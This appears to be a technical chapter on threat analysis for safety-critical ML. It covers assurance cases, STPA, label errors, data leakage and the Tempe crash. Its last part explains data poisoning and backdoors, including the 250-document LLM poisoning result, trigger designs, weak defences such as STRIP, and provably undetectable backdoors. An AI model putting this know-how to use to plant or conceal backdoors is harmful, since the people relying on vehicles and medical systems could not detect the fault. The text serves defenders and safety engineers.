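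The French programme Confiance.ai extends the analysis from failure modes to the safety argument. *Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases* (Adeljouma, Chenevier and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Engineers first model the workflow, including the items that each activity consumes and produces. They then ask how each activity can fail and what properties its items should have. For each property they build an assurance case, which breaks a goal such as "the ML system is robust" into smaller goals until evidence can support each one. The evidence often requires new verification activities, which the engineers add to the workflow.

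With labelling, for instance, the failure mode might be that annotators skip people in wheelchairs. The property at risk is data quality, and the argument might rest on a second team relabelling a sample of images that contain wheelchairs. Relabelling is also an activity that can fail, perhaps because both teams follow the same vague instructions. *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification* (Mussot, Jenn and colleagues, 2024) describes tools that automatically produce verification plans from such models. The tools can only plan for the properties and activities that somebody has entered.

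Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a long-established engineering technique, is based on asking how parts can fail. Khlaaf considers it unsuitable for AI because it assumes that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, while software and learned models fail systematically. It also concentrates on single parts and misses failures that emerge from the whole system. The first point is a reason not to calculate failure rates for a training script, but a team can still ask how the script might fail. The second point is more serious and is the main reason to carry out a separate analysis that starts from the harm.

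### Working back from harm

In a fault tree, an engineer puts the harmful event at the top and works down through its possible causes. For example, a car might fail to brake for a person only if its camera and radar both miss that person. Fog, a gap in the training data or a printed pattern on a jacket could each make the camera miss them. If heavy rain can blind both sensors, it belongs in both branches, and the second sensor adds less protection than it would if the two failed independently.

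Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give an example from hands-off driving. The car is allowed to offer this feature only on motorways. On a similar road near a motorway, the perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway, the car offers the feature, and the driver accepts and lets go of the wheel. The conventional analysis rates severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, which gives the grade QM, meaning that no automotive safety integrity level applies. With an exposure of 3, the function would have received the lowest such level. An analysis of hazards that arise without any malfunction gives the same ratings for severity and controllability. Because both are above zero, the standard for such hazards requires further assessment of the remaining risk. A tree of causes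 then leads back to a problem in what the model has learned.

Abbaspour and colleagues assume the remaining risk is too high and do not measure it. Their example still shows that a team cannot drop a component from the threat analysis just because of its grade.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out five steps, illustrated here with the braking system:

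1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards and the boundary of the system. One hazard is that the car comes too close to a person.
2. Draw the control structure. The braking controller commands the brakes and receives a list of objects from the detector.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. The controller might not brake for a person, brake too late, or brake hard on an empty road.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur.
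5. Derive requirements that prevent it.

STPA is attractive mainly because it can reveal unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. For example, the detector might miss a person in every third video frame, which its specification allows, while the tracking software ignores any object that does not appear in three consecutive frames, as its own specification requires. The car would never brake for this person, and an analysis of either part alone would find nothing wrong.

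STPA takes more effort than going through a catalogue. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that someone who already works in system safety can learn it within a few weeks. The analyst must then question in depth the people who know the design and its deployment, although later analyses can often reuse parts of the first.

Analyses that start from harm tend to stop at a box labelled "the model misclassifies the object", because the analyst knows more about the vehicle than about the training process. Analyses that start from activities produce many possible faults without showing which could hurt anyone. It therefore makes sense to do both, join them at the model's wrong output, and then check a catalogue for attacks that both missed. For a low-criticality component, a catalogue and a single session on the activities may be enough.

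### A frozen collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a controller that looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 GB, which are too large for older aircraft computers. It also describes an alternative that approximates the tables with 45 neural networks totaling about 3 MB.

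*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) lists the system's seven numerical inputs. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, select one of the 45 networks. The other five, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, go into that network. Developers trained the networks to reproduce an existing table of scores, as *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains, so they needed neither field data nor human labels. This example assumes that the networks do not change in service.

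These facts remove much of a typical list. There are no annotators to make mistakes, no street scenes to choose badly, no images for an attacker to alter and no field data through which to poison an update. Several threats remain:

- The table itself may be wrong, in which case the networks will reproduce its mistakes.
- An insider may alter the table or the trained weights.
- A faulty sensor or an attacker may supply a false position for the other aircraft.
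- The software may select the wrong network.
- The networks may approximate the table badly in some situations. The developers did find such regions and changed the training to improve them.

Working back from a collision adds another threat to the list. Each advisory changes the flight path and therefore the next input, so a series of small departures from the table could lead to a collision even if each one looks harmless. The 2018 work found in simulation that the networks performed as well as the table. The 2022 work checked the whole loop by working backwards from unsafe states, and found an early prototype unsafe. These results are compatible because a simulation covers only the encounters chosen for it.

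Having so few inputs also allows stronger evidence. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that can prove properties of one of these networks over a whole range of inputs. Delseny and colleagues mention one such property, that the system gives no unnecessary advice to turn. A proof about a single network does not cover a sequence of advisories, so the threat from the loop stays on the list.

The design can also change the threat list. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies a hybrid that combines the networks with a lookup table whose answers are provably correct. This reduces the threat from bad approximation but adds the threat that the software uses the network when it should use the table. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) sets out an assurance case for ACAS Xu. The case is based on a draft of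 the aviation standard, so parts of it may still have to change.

### A hospital risk score

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of sudden deterioration. Nurses receive an alert when the estimate exceeds 20%. The hospital retrains the model on its own patient records every three months.

The hospital's model may also have few inputs, but it differs in almost every other way. Hundreds of staff enter data, and bedside devices and laboratories supply more. The labels come from patients' later outcomes. The population changes with the seasons, and the records change whenever a laboratory switches its units or the hospital revises its forms. Anyone who can alter enough records can influence the next version of the model, so the hospital has to reconsider poisoning before each retraining. It also has to consider disclosure, because the model may reveal information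 about the patients in its training data.

The most awkward threat can arise without an attacker or a mistake. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags all 100, nurses act early, and only 10 deteriorate. The records now show a 10% risk for this pattern. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for treatment, the new model may stop sending alerts for these patients, and up to 40 of the next 100 could deteriorate without warning. People analysing the labelling activity can find this threat if they ask what the label "did not deteriorate" means for a treated patient.

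STPA adds threats involving the alert, which may reach a nurse who has gone off duty or come so often that staff learn to ignore it. Analysts who also want to cover malicious data should check whether their software supports this. *SAMD* (2026), which concerns false data in ML-enabled medical devices, reports that three existing STPA tools cover only device failures.

### What an entry should contain

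Each entry should state how the threat leads to harm, which facts it depends on and who is responsible for it. The table gives this information for the hospital's treated patients.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat | Successful treatment hides the risk that prompted it |
| Origin | Accidental |
| Facts it depends on | Staff act on the score; the hospital retrains on its own records |
| Activity and item | Labelling of new training data |
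| Access an attacker needs | Not applicable |
| Error, and how it shows | Scores fall for certain patients after retraining, while accuracy on recent records may stay high |
| Failure and hazard | The nurse receives no alert, and treatment comes too late |
| Criticality | The level assigned to the alert function |
| Property at risk | Data quality |
| Defences and what they leave open | Records mark who received early treatment, but not all treatment follows an alert |
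| Owner and next review | A named data scientist, before each retraining |

How an error shows itself determines where it can be caught. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that some faults do not show up in the input data. For example, a damaged weight can make a detector miss a person in an ordinary image, and a monitor that checks only for unusual images will not detect the fault.

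### Common mistakes

Many threat lists include entries that are not threats. "Collision with a pedestrian" is a hazard, "lack of robustness" is a missing property, and "no access control" is a missing defence. A developer cannot learn from any of these what might happen to which item. The same is true of vague entries such as "bad data", which a team can always claim to have dealt with.

Teams also tend to remove a threat from the list once they have a defence against it. The entry should stay, with the defence recorded in its own field, because otherwise nobody will notice when a switch to a cheaper supplier or a new software version removes the defence.

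Scores can also mislead, and in a safety-critical system a low average is a poor reason to set aside a threat that could kill someone. Mauri and Damiani rank their threats with DREAD, which averages five ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering with the solar company's training data averages 4.4 (7, 2, 6, 2 and 5), and spoofing averages 4.0. A threat with the maximum damage of 10 and a rating of 2 for everything else would average only 3.6 and rank below both. Mauri and Damiani concede that the ratings are subjective and use them only for a quick first assessment.

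## Errors in the specification and the data

Many accidental threats come from mistakes made before training, when people decide what the system should do and collect and label the examples. Training cannot correct these mistakes. A model that fits its data well reproduces the data's defects, and if the test data have the same defects, it also passes its tests.

### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) quotes a definition in which people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are "more diverse than the system's explicit and concrete specification". The gap arises because the environment, the system, and the system's interactions with people and other machines are complex and unpredictable. It also arises because decisions pass from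 a person to a system that lacks the person's understanding of context. Human drivers already know that a child may follow a ball into the road, but the developers of an automated car have to specify this or provide examples of it.

The operational design domain (ODD) can have a similar gap. Developers usually define it by road type, speed, weather and light, and can easily forget to include how people behave on those roads. Once the ODD includes a street, the system will encounter whatever happens there, including behaviour the developers didn't list.

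### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 107 metres away and could have stopped in roughly 40 metres, even within the software's limits on braking.

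The software predicted an object's path partly from its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. It had no such default for pedestrians away from a crossing, though it could predict from a person's movement that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. Its classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and after each change it stopped using her earlier positions. For most of the approach it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

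Uber had restricted its tests in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and certain kinds of road, weather and road surface. None of these limits kept the car away from pedestrians crossing between junctions, and the software had no function to anticipate them. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, their operators occasionally met such pedestrians, and the company trained operators to expect them. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk.

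The omission was one of several causes. The software delayed braking for a second after it detected an emergency, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Developers can find this kind of omission by comparing the specification with what happens on the road, using operators' reports and observation. At the investigators' request, the city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day on that stretch of road, although an event nearby probably raised the number. Uber could have done such a count before it started testing.

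### Missing and rare conditions

Even if the ODD is complete, the data may not cover it. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 people in a set of training images use wheelchairs. A detector that misses all 20 loses only 0.2 percentage points of its average detection rate, so training does little to correct these misses. This is why, as the National Academies point out, ML methods make more mistakes in uncommon situations.

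*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 experts on automated driving. One said that most datasets capture sunny conditions, and that models perform poorly in rain or at night. Another pointed out that labelling guidelines cannot cover scenarios nobody has foreseen.

The symptom is a good average score that hides poor results in particular conditions. Developers can find it by counting the examples for each combination of conditions in the ODD and reporting the results for each combination separately. Abbaspour and colleagues require that the accuracy of their motorway detector vary by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas or between dry and wet roads.

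Error rates measured on small groups need careful interpretation. If a test set contains 20 wheelchair users and the detector finds them all, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 wheelchair users with no misses.

A random sample of street scenes contains few examples of rare conditions. Developers can instead divide the scenes into groups, such as day and night, and sample each group separately, taking extra examples from the small groups. Delseny and colleagues warn that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative if the distribution of the whole population is unknown, as it is on public roads. If the ODD itself is not fully known, they would restrict the model's use.

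### Random and systematic label errors

Some label errors are random, as when a tired annotator occasionally skips a box. Others are systematic and recur in the same kind of case, often because the instructions are unclear. One expert whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed recalled doubts about whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. With enough data, a model can average out many random errors, but it learns systematic ones as if they were correct.

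Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They flagged likely mistakes with confident learning, which compares the labels with a trained model's predictions. Five people then checked each flagged example, or each one in a sample for the largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

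On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 5.8% for the ImageNet validation set (labelled photographs) and 10.1% for QuickDraw (drawings). These are minimum figures because nobody checked the examples that the method had not flagged. Most of the errors were systematic.

In object detection, a missing box is a more common error than a wrong class. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four well-known datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. The table shows the errors in the original labels as a percentage of the number of those labels. The stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high for which at least 80% of the annotators' judgments agreed on the class.

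| Dataset | Missing, all objects | Missing, stricter count | Wrong class, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The 57.4% figure for KITTI overstates how careless its annotators were, because it includes tiny objects and regions that they had deliberately marked "don't care". But excluding these may be too lenient for safety, because a person who looks small in the image is often just far away, and a fast car has to detect such people early. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

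These gaps change the test results considerably. The 2026 study by Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. A detector trained on KITTI's original labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3 when tested against the new ones. A general-purpose detector not tuned on KITTI rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The first detector had probably learned from the incomplete labels to ignore distant objects, which raised its score when the test labels were incomplete too. Rankings stayed largely stable across the four datasets, but on KITTI a different model ranked first.

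Disagreement between annotators is a symptom of random errors, and labelling a sample a second time will reveal most of them. Software can help choose the sample. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) use confident learning to flag doubtful labels on images of traffic signs. People then check and correct these labels, and the result becomes evidence in an assurance case.

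If such software finds no errors, that is only weak evidence that the labels are correct. On KITTI, the most effective method in the 2026 study took the objects that a detector reported but the labels omitted, and ranked them by the detector's confidence. It found 62% of the real label errors, and 43% of its alarms were false. Three specialised methods did worse, although they had performed well on artificial errors. Finding systematic errors also requires new instructions or an independent source, such as a laser scanner.

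### How wrong labels distort a test

Suppose a test set has two classes, "person" and "no person". The model's true error rate e is 1%, and a share q = 3% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The test counts an error whenever the model and the label disagree, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong:

measured error = e(1 − q) + q(1 − e) = 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0394

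The measured error is about 3.9%, almost four times the true error of 1%. Out of 10,000 images, the test counts 394 as mistakes, but in 297 of these the model is right and the label is wrong. Only 97 are real mistakes, and the test misses 3 more because the model's wrong answer matches a wrong label. Most of the measured error therefore comes from wrong labels. A model with half the true error would still have a measured error of 3.5%, and a perfect model would have a measured error of 3%.

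If the measured error m and the fraction of wrong labels q are known, the true error is e = (m − q)/(1 − 2q). But this correction is very sensitive to q. If q could be anywhere between 2.5% and 3.5%, the true error could be anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.5%. Having people recheck the 394 cases where the model and the label disagree is safer, and would uncover 297 of the 300 wrong labels.

Systematic labelling errors can instead make the measured error lower than the true error. Suppose the 3% of images with wrong labels all show wheelchair users whom annotators marked as "no person", and the model has learned to ignore wheelchair users because its training data contain the same mistake. If the model is wrong on 1% of the other 97% of images, the measured error is 0.97%, while the true error is 3.97%. Rechecking the images where the model and the labels disagree would not reveal the problem,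 because they agree about every wheelchair user.

Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more closely than smaller ones did. At the existing error rates, correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked. On ImageNet, however, a rise of 6% in the prevalence of wrongly labelled test images would have let a small network outperform a larger one on the corrected labels. A team with noisier data could therefore choose the worse model because it scored higher on the uncorrected test set.

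### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when a model can use information during training that it would not have in use. The most common form is an overlap between the training and test data. For example, a car's camera records many nearly identical images each second. If developers split these images at random between the training and test sets, most test images will closely match a training image, and the model can score well by memorising the scene.

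*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners. One had caused leakage by pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. The model then performed unexpectedly well in scenarios for which the team had little data. The design and verification engineers interviewed said they had never come across leakage in their work, perhaps only because nobody had looked for it.

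*Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) describes earlier work on brain scans in which researchers split individual image slices at random between training and test sets, although slices from the same patient look almost alike. This inflated the test accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four datasets.

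The remedy is to keep all data from one patient, drive or place in either the training set or the test set. Place matters because cars return to the same streets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets whose training and test data often cover the same locations. Systems that build road maps from sensor data performed significantly worse when the researchers tested them in areas that were not in the training data.

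Software that compares images can find copies and near-copies. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that, by the looser of its two measures, 3% of COCO's 2017 validation images overlap with the training images. But the software will not recognise that two different slices come from the same patient, so developers also need records of where each image came from.

Records of which patient each image came from are often missing. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public collection of brain tumour scans with 1,600 test images. Only 201 of these could be matched to an original dataset that identifies the patients. Of those, 192 had another slice from the same patient in the training data. It is unknown how many of the other 1,399 do.

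### Misleading correlations

Training reinforces a model's use of any feature that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the task. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. Similarly, if nearly all the pedestrians in a training set are on marked crossings, a detector may rely on the stripes and miss someone crossing in the middle of the block.

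A model that relies on misleading correlations scores high on test data from the same source as its training data and much lower on data from elsewhere. Leakage between training and test data can produce the same pattern, and a model can be affected by both problems. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* cites a study that lists misleading correlations and patient overlap between training and test data among the main reasons early models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images failed in clinical practice.

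To check for a misleading correlation, developers need examples that break it, such as dogs on snow and bears on grass. They can also erase the person from a picture of a crossing and see whether the detector still reports a person. These tests only cover correlations that somebody already suspects. Methods that highlight the parts of an image that led to a decision can suggest other correlations to test.

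### Simulated data

Developers use simulation for scenes too rare or dangerous to record, but simulated images differ from real ones in texture, lighting, sensor noise and the way people move. A model can learn to rely on details that exist only in the simulator. It then does well on simulated test images and worse on real ones, a problem the National Academies call sim-to-real shift.

One way to check simulated data is to recreate recorded scenes in the simulator and compare the model's outputs on each real scene and its simulated copy. If the detector finds 99% of the simulated pedestrians but only 90% of the real ones, its simulated results are too optimistic. Another is to train one model with the simulated images and one without, and test both on real data.

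Developers need the simulator most for rare scenes, but they have few or no real recordings of these scenes, so neither check fully covers them. Developers can fill part of this gap by staging scenes with dummies on a test track. For the rest, they have to assume that a simulator that is realistic for ordinary scenes is also realistic for rare ones, and they should state this assumption in the safety argument.

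### The properties these threats call for

A specification is complete if it states a required behaviour or an explicit exclusion for every condition that the ODD permits. Nobody can prove completeness for an open road, so the evidence has to include a comparison of the specification with real operation and a way to add what the developers missed. After the Tempe crash, for example, the specification would need a requirement covering people who cross between junctions, and the data would need to include such people.

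Accurate data have labels that match reality. The required accuracy depends on the model error that the test has to detect. A test set with 3% wrong labels cannot easily confirm a model error rate of 1%, so the team has to correct the labels first or measure the label error rate very precisely.

Representative data cover the conditions of the operational design domain (ODD) in known proportions and include enough examples of each rare condition to support a separate result for it.

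Traceable data lets an assessor follow each item back to its source and through every processing step. For an image of a street scene, the record would include the drive, the place, the annotator and the version of the labelling instructions. This record lets developers keep related images together when they split the data for training and testing. If one version of the instructions left out scooters, developers can find the affected images and correct their labels. The record also helps them investigate deliberate tampering.

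Traceability also has to connect the data with the safety requirements. According to Abbaspour and colleagues' summary, ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the corresponding dataset requirements. Before a team deletes its night images of wheelchair users, for example, it should be able to see which requirement depends on them.

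## Poisoned data and compromised components

In a data poisoning attack, someone changes part of the training data so that the model learns a harmful behaviour. The developers then train the model, test it and install it in the car without knowing that anything is wrong. An attacker with access to a supplier's model or the training software may achieve the same result without changing the data.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

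Training searches for the parameters that best fit the data. An attacker searches for data that will lead training to the wrong parameters, so one optimisation problem contains another:

maximise A(θ(P)) over all P with |P| ≤ k,

where θ(P) = argmin Σ L(f_θ(x), y), minimised over θ and summed over all (x, y) in D ∪ P

D is the clean training data, and P is the set of at most k poisoned examples that the attacker inserts, each with an input x and a label y. The second line describes ordinary training, where f_θ is the model with parameters θ, L is the loss, and θ(P) denotes the parameters that minimize the total loss on D and P together. A measures how well the trained model achieves the attacker's goal, for instance by the share of people in a certain jacket whom the detector misses.

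An exact solution would require retraining the model for every possible P, but attackers don't need one. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) succeeded with a simple procedure from earlier work. Defenders have the most influence over k, which depends on who can add or change data.

### Lower accuracy, chosen inputs and backdoors

Some attacks lower the model's overall accuracy, and these are the easiest to notice because a test on clean data shows the damage. A targeted attack affects only a few inputs chosen in advance, such as one sign at one junction. A backdoor makes the model misbehave on any input that contains a trigger, and leaves it accurate on everything else.

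Carlini and Terzis tried targeted attacks and backdoors on models trained to match images with captions, using 3 million captioned images from the web. Three poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image in 40% of trials. With 300 poisoned images, a small patch placed on other pictures changed their classification about half the time. The attacks did not significantly lower any model's score on the usual accuracy test.

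### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a detector is wrong on 1% of ordinary images and on 99% of images with the trigger. If a share t of the test images contains the trigger, then

measured error = 0.01 × (1 − t) + 0.99 × t

If the test set contains no triggered images, t is 0 and the measured error is 1%, the same as for a clean model. One triggered image among 10,000 raises the measured error only to 1.01%.

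Testing can miss the poisoning even if the test data contain the trigger. If developers split a poisoned dataset at random, some triggered images end up in the test set with the attacker's labels. The model's answers then match those labels, so the test counts no mistakes, as with systematic labelling errors. Test data should therefore come from a different source than the training data and be handled by different people.

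Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) show in *STRIP* that a model with a backdoor can still classify clean inputs accurately, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. They added a small square to 600 of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and labelled all 600 as "7". The trained model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, but it classified 99.86% of digits with the square as "7".

### Routes into a project

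In the table, a closed dataset is one that the company records and labels entirely itself, and to which it adds nothing from outside.

| Route | What an attacker could do | Does a closed dataset remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped or bought data | Publish or sell altered examples | Yes |
| Outside labellers | Mislabel chosen images | Yes, but employees could still do so |
| Pre-trained models | Supply weights that contain a backdoor | No |
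| Software packages | Alter data, weights or random numbers during training | No |
| Data from vehicles or devices in service | Stage scenes for the cameras, or send false data from a hacked device | Yes, as long as the dataset stays closed after deployment |

A closed dataset protects against outsiders who tamper with data, but not against insiders or compromised components. For example, a company that takes all its own street photos may still start from a vision model that an unknown third party trained on web images.

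A newly trained model can inherit a backdoor from an existing one. Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" because the small one runs faster. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes backdoors that pass from teacher to student in models that handle images and text. The effect was limited when only a small share of the data was poisoned, but it grew quickly beyond a threshold. The student's captions for clean images stayed about as good as before.

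Training on data from the field adds examples to a dataset that was fixed during development. In federated learning, devices train on their own data and send back only changes to the model, so the developer never sees the examples. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who controlled no more than 1% of the participants planted a fully effective backdoor in the shared model. For data that aircraft systems collect in service, EASA wants applicants to have "proper means" of ensuring integrity, but lets them choose the means.

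### The 2025 study of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor a language model even as the training dataset grows. Developers used to think an attacker needed to control a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the paper in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained each configuration three times. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

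At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, when developers later adapt a trained model to a task. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

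Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that commercial models later receive. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

### How far the result applies to perception

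The evidence for models that process images is less clear. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacks the kind of model that Carlini and Terzis studied. The attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off, which fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters most. But the number needed differed between datasets.

Poisoning a very small share of the training data can fail to implant a backdoor in models that answer questions about pictures. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), no backdoor took hold when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), some image triggers worked poorly when 1% of the data was poisoned and reliably at about 5%. These results do not contradict the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, because 0.1% of a small fine-tuning set may be only a handful of images.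 To separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share, an experiment would have to vary the size of the dataset while keeping that number fixed, as that study did with text.

A team should therefore not count on a large dataset to dilute poisoned images. It should also not treat 250 as a threshold, because the number probably depends on the trigger, the model and the behaviour.

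*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) leaves little doubt that backdoors can affect driving perception. The study tested attacks on models that assign a class, such as "car" or "road", to every pixel of a street scene. Across three models and four kinds of attack, the success rate was between 91% and 98%. One model's accuracy on clean images hardly changed, scoring 0.632 without an attack and between 0.626 and 0.631 with one. Another model's score fell from 0.589 to as low as 0.491, a drop that a careful developer might notice.

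The attack's success also depended on the class. It made the model label cars as road at a rate of 94% and people as road at 75%, but it almost never worked on trains, which were rare in the data. Being rare hardly protects trains, because a model with few examples of them is likely to recognise them badly anyway. Zhang and colleagues also built backdoors that respond only to a trigger on a red car. A tester who guessed the trigger but put it on a blue car would see nothing wrong.

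A trigger can look ordinary, like the delivery rider with a yellow helmet in *BadDreamer* (2026). *BadDreamer* attacks a model that predicts how a traffic scene will develop, and a second component plans the car's path from that prediction. The backdoor affected the final driving decision in 86% of cases with the intended rider, but also in 25% with a rider in blue and 31% with a yellow bicycle. Because similar objects can activate it, such a backdoor could hurt people when no attacker is present, but testers also have some chance of finding it.

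### Provenance records and filtering

Provenance records make data traceable, but they cannot show that a source was honest. They are most useful once a team suspects a supplier, because the team can then remove everything from that supplier and retrain.

Checking a random sample is a weak way to find poisoned data. If 250 of 10 million images are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has a 2.5% chance of containing any of them. For a 95% chance, the team would have to inspect about 120,000 images, and the inspectors would also have to recognise a poisoned image. Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct, so inspectors cannot find them by looking for wrong labels. *Mirage* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on detectors that use laser scans. The attacker adds a pattern to cars in the training data without changing any labels, then tests the pattern on pedestrians and cyclists.

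Automatic filters look for examples that are statistically unusual. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) presents a filter for image-caption pairs that first sets aside a small group of suspicious pairs. It found every poisoned pair when this group contained 50 to 400 pairs, but did worse with larger groups because they included too many harmless ones. A developer who doesn't know how many examples are poisoned has to partly guess the right group size.

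Developers can also continue training the model on data they trust. When Zhang and colleagues did this with a clean set equal to 10% of the data, the attack's success rate at making the model label cars as road fell from 94% to 53%, which would still be unacceptable in a car.

### Detecting triggers with STRIP

STRIP, a method from Gao and colleagues, checks each input while the model is in use. It overlays several other images on the incoming one in turn, and the model classifies each mixture. The classifications vary with the overlay for a normal image, but tend to stay the same if the image contains a strong trigger. STRIP measures this variation as entropy and raises an alarm when the entropy is too low.

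STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs on three sets of small images when its false alarm rate was set at 1%, and on two of these sets it had no misses and no false alarms. Ten overlays took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 5 for the classification. But a false alarm rate of 1% would mean 18 false alarms a minute in a camera that records 30 frames a second.

EASA cites STRIP as an example of a technique for verifying a model's robustness against poisoning before it enters service. STRIP is awkward to use this way because it can recognise a triggered input only if somebody supplies one, and developers don't know the trigger. If it raises no alarm on clean test images, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Developers could instead plant a known backdoor in a copy of their model and measure how often STRIP flags inputs containing the trigger, but this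 would test STRIP rather than the original model.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on certain classes of object. It also fails on tasks other than simple classification. When Zhang and colleagues adapted it to street scenes, it did no better than chance, and none of the other five defences they tried was reliable.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect efficiently

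Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. In their setting, the attacker is the company that trains the model. It keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input to change the model's output.

They construct backdoors in two ways. The first works for any model and uses digital signatures, the cryptographic method that proves who sent a message. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs cannot feasibly find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. The second hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker trains on the correct data with the correct algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. Both results rest on standard assumptions that certain mathematical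 problems are hard to solve.

The second construction covers only certain simple models, including networks with one hidden layer, and not the deep networks in a modern car. The first is the more serious obstacle for a carmaker that buys a detector and can only query it, because no amount of testing can then rule out a backdoor.

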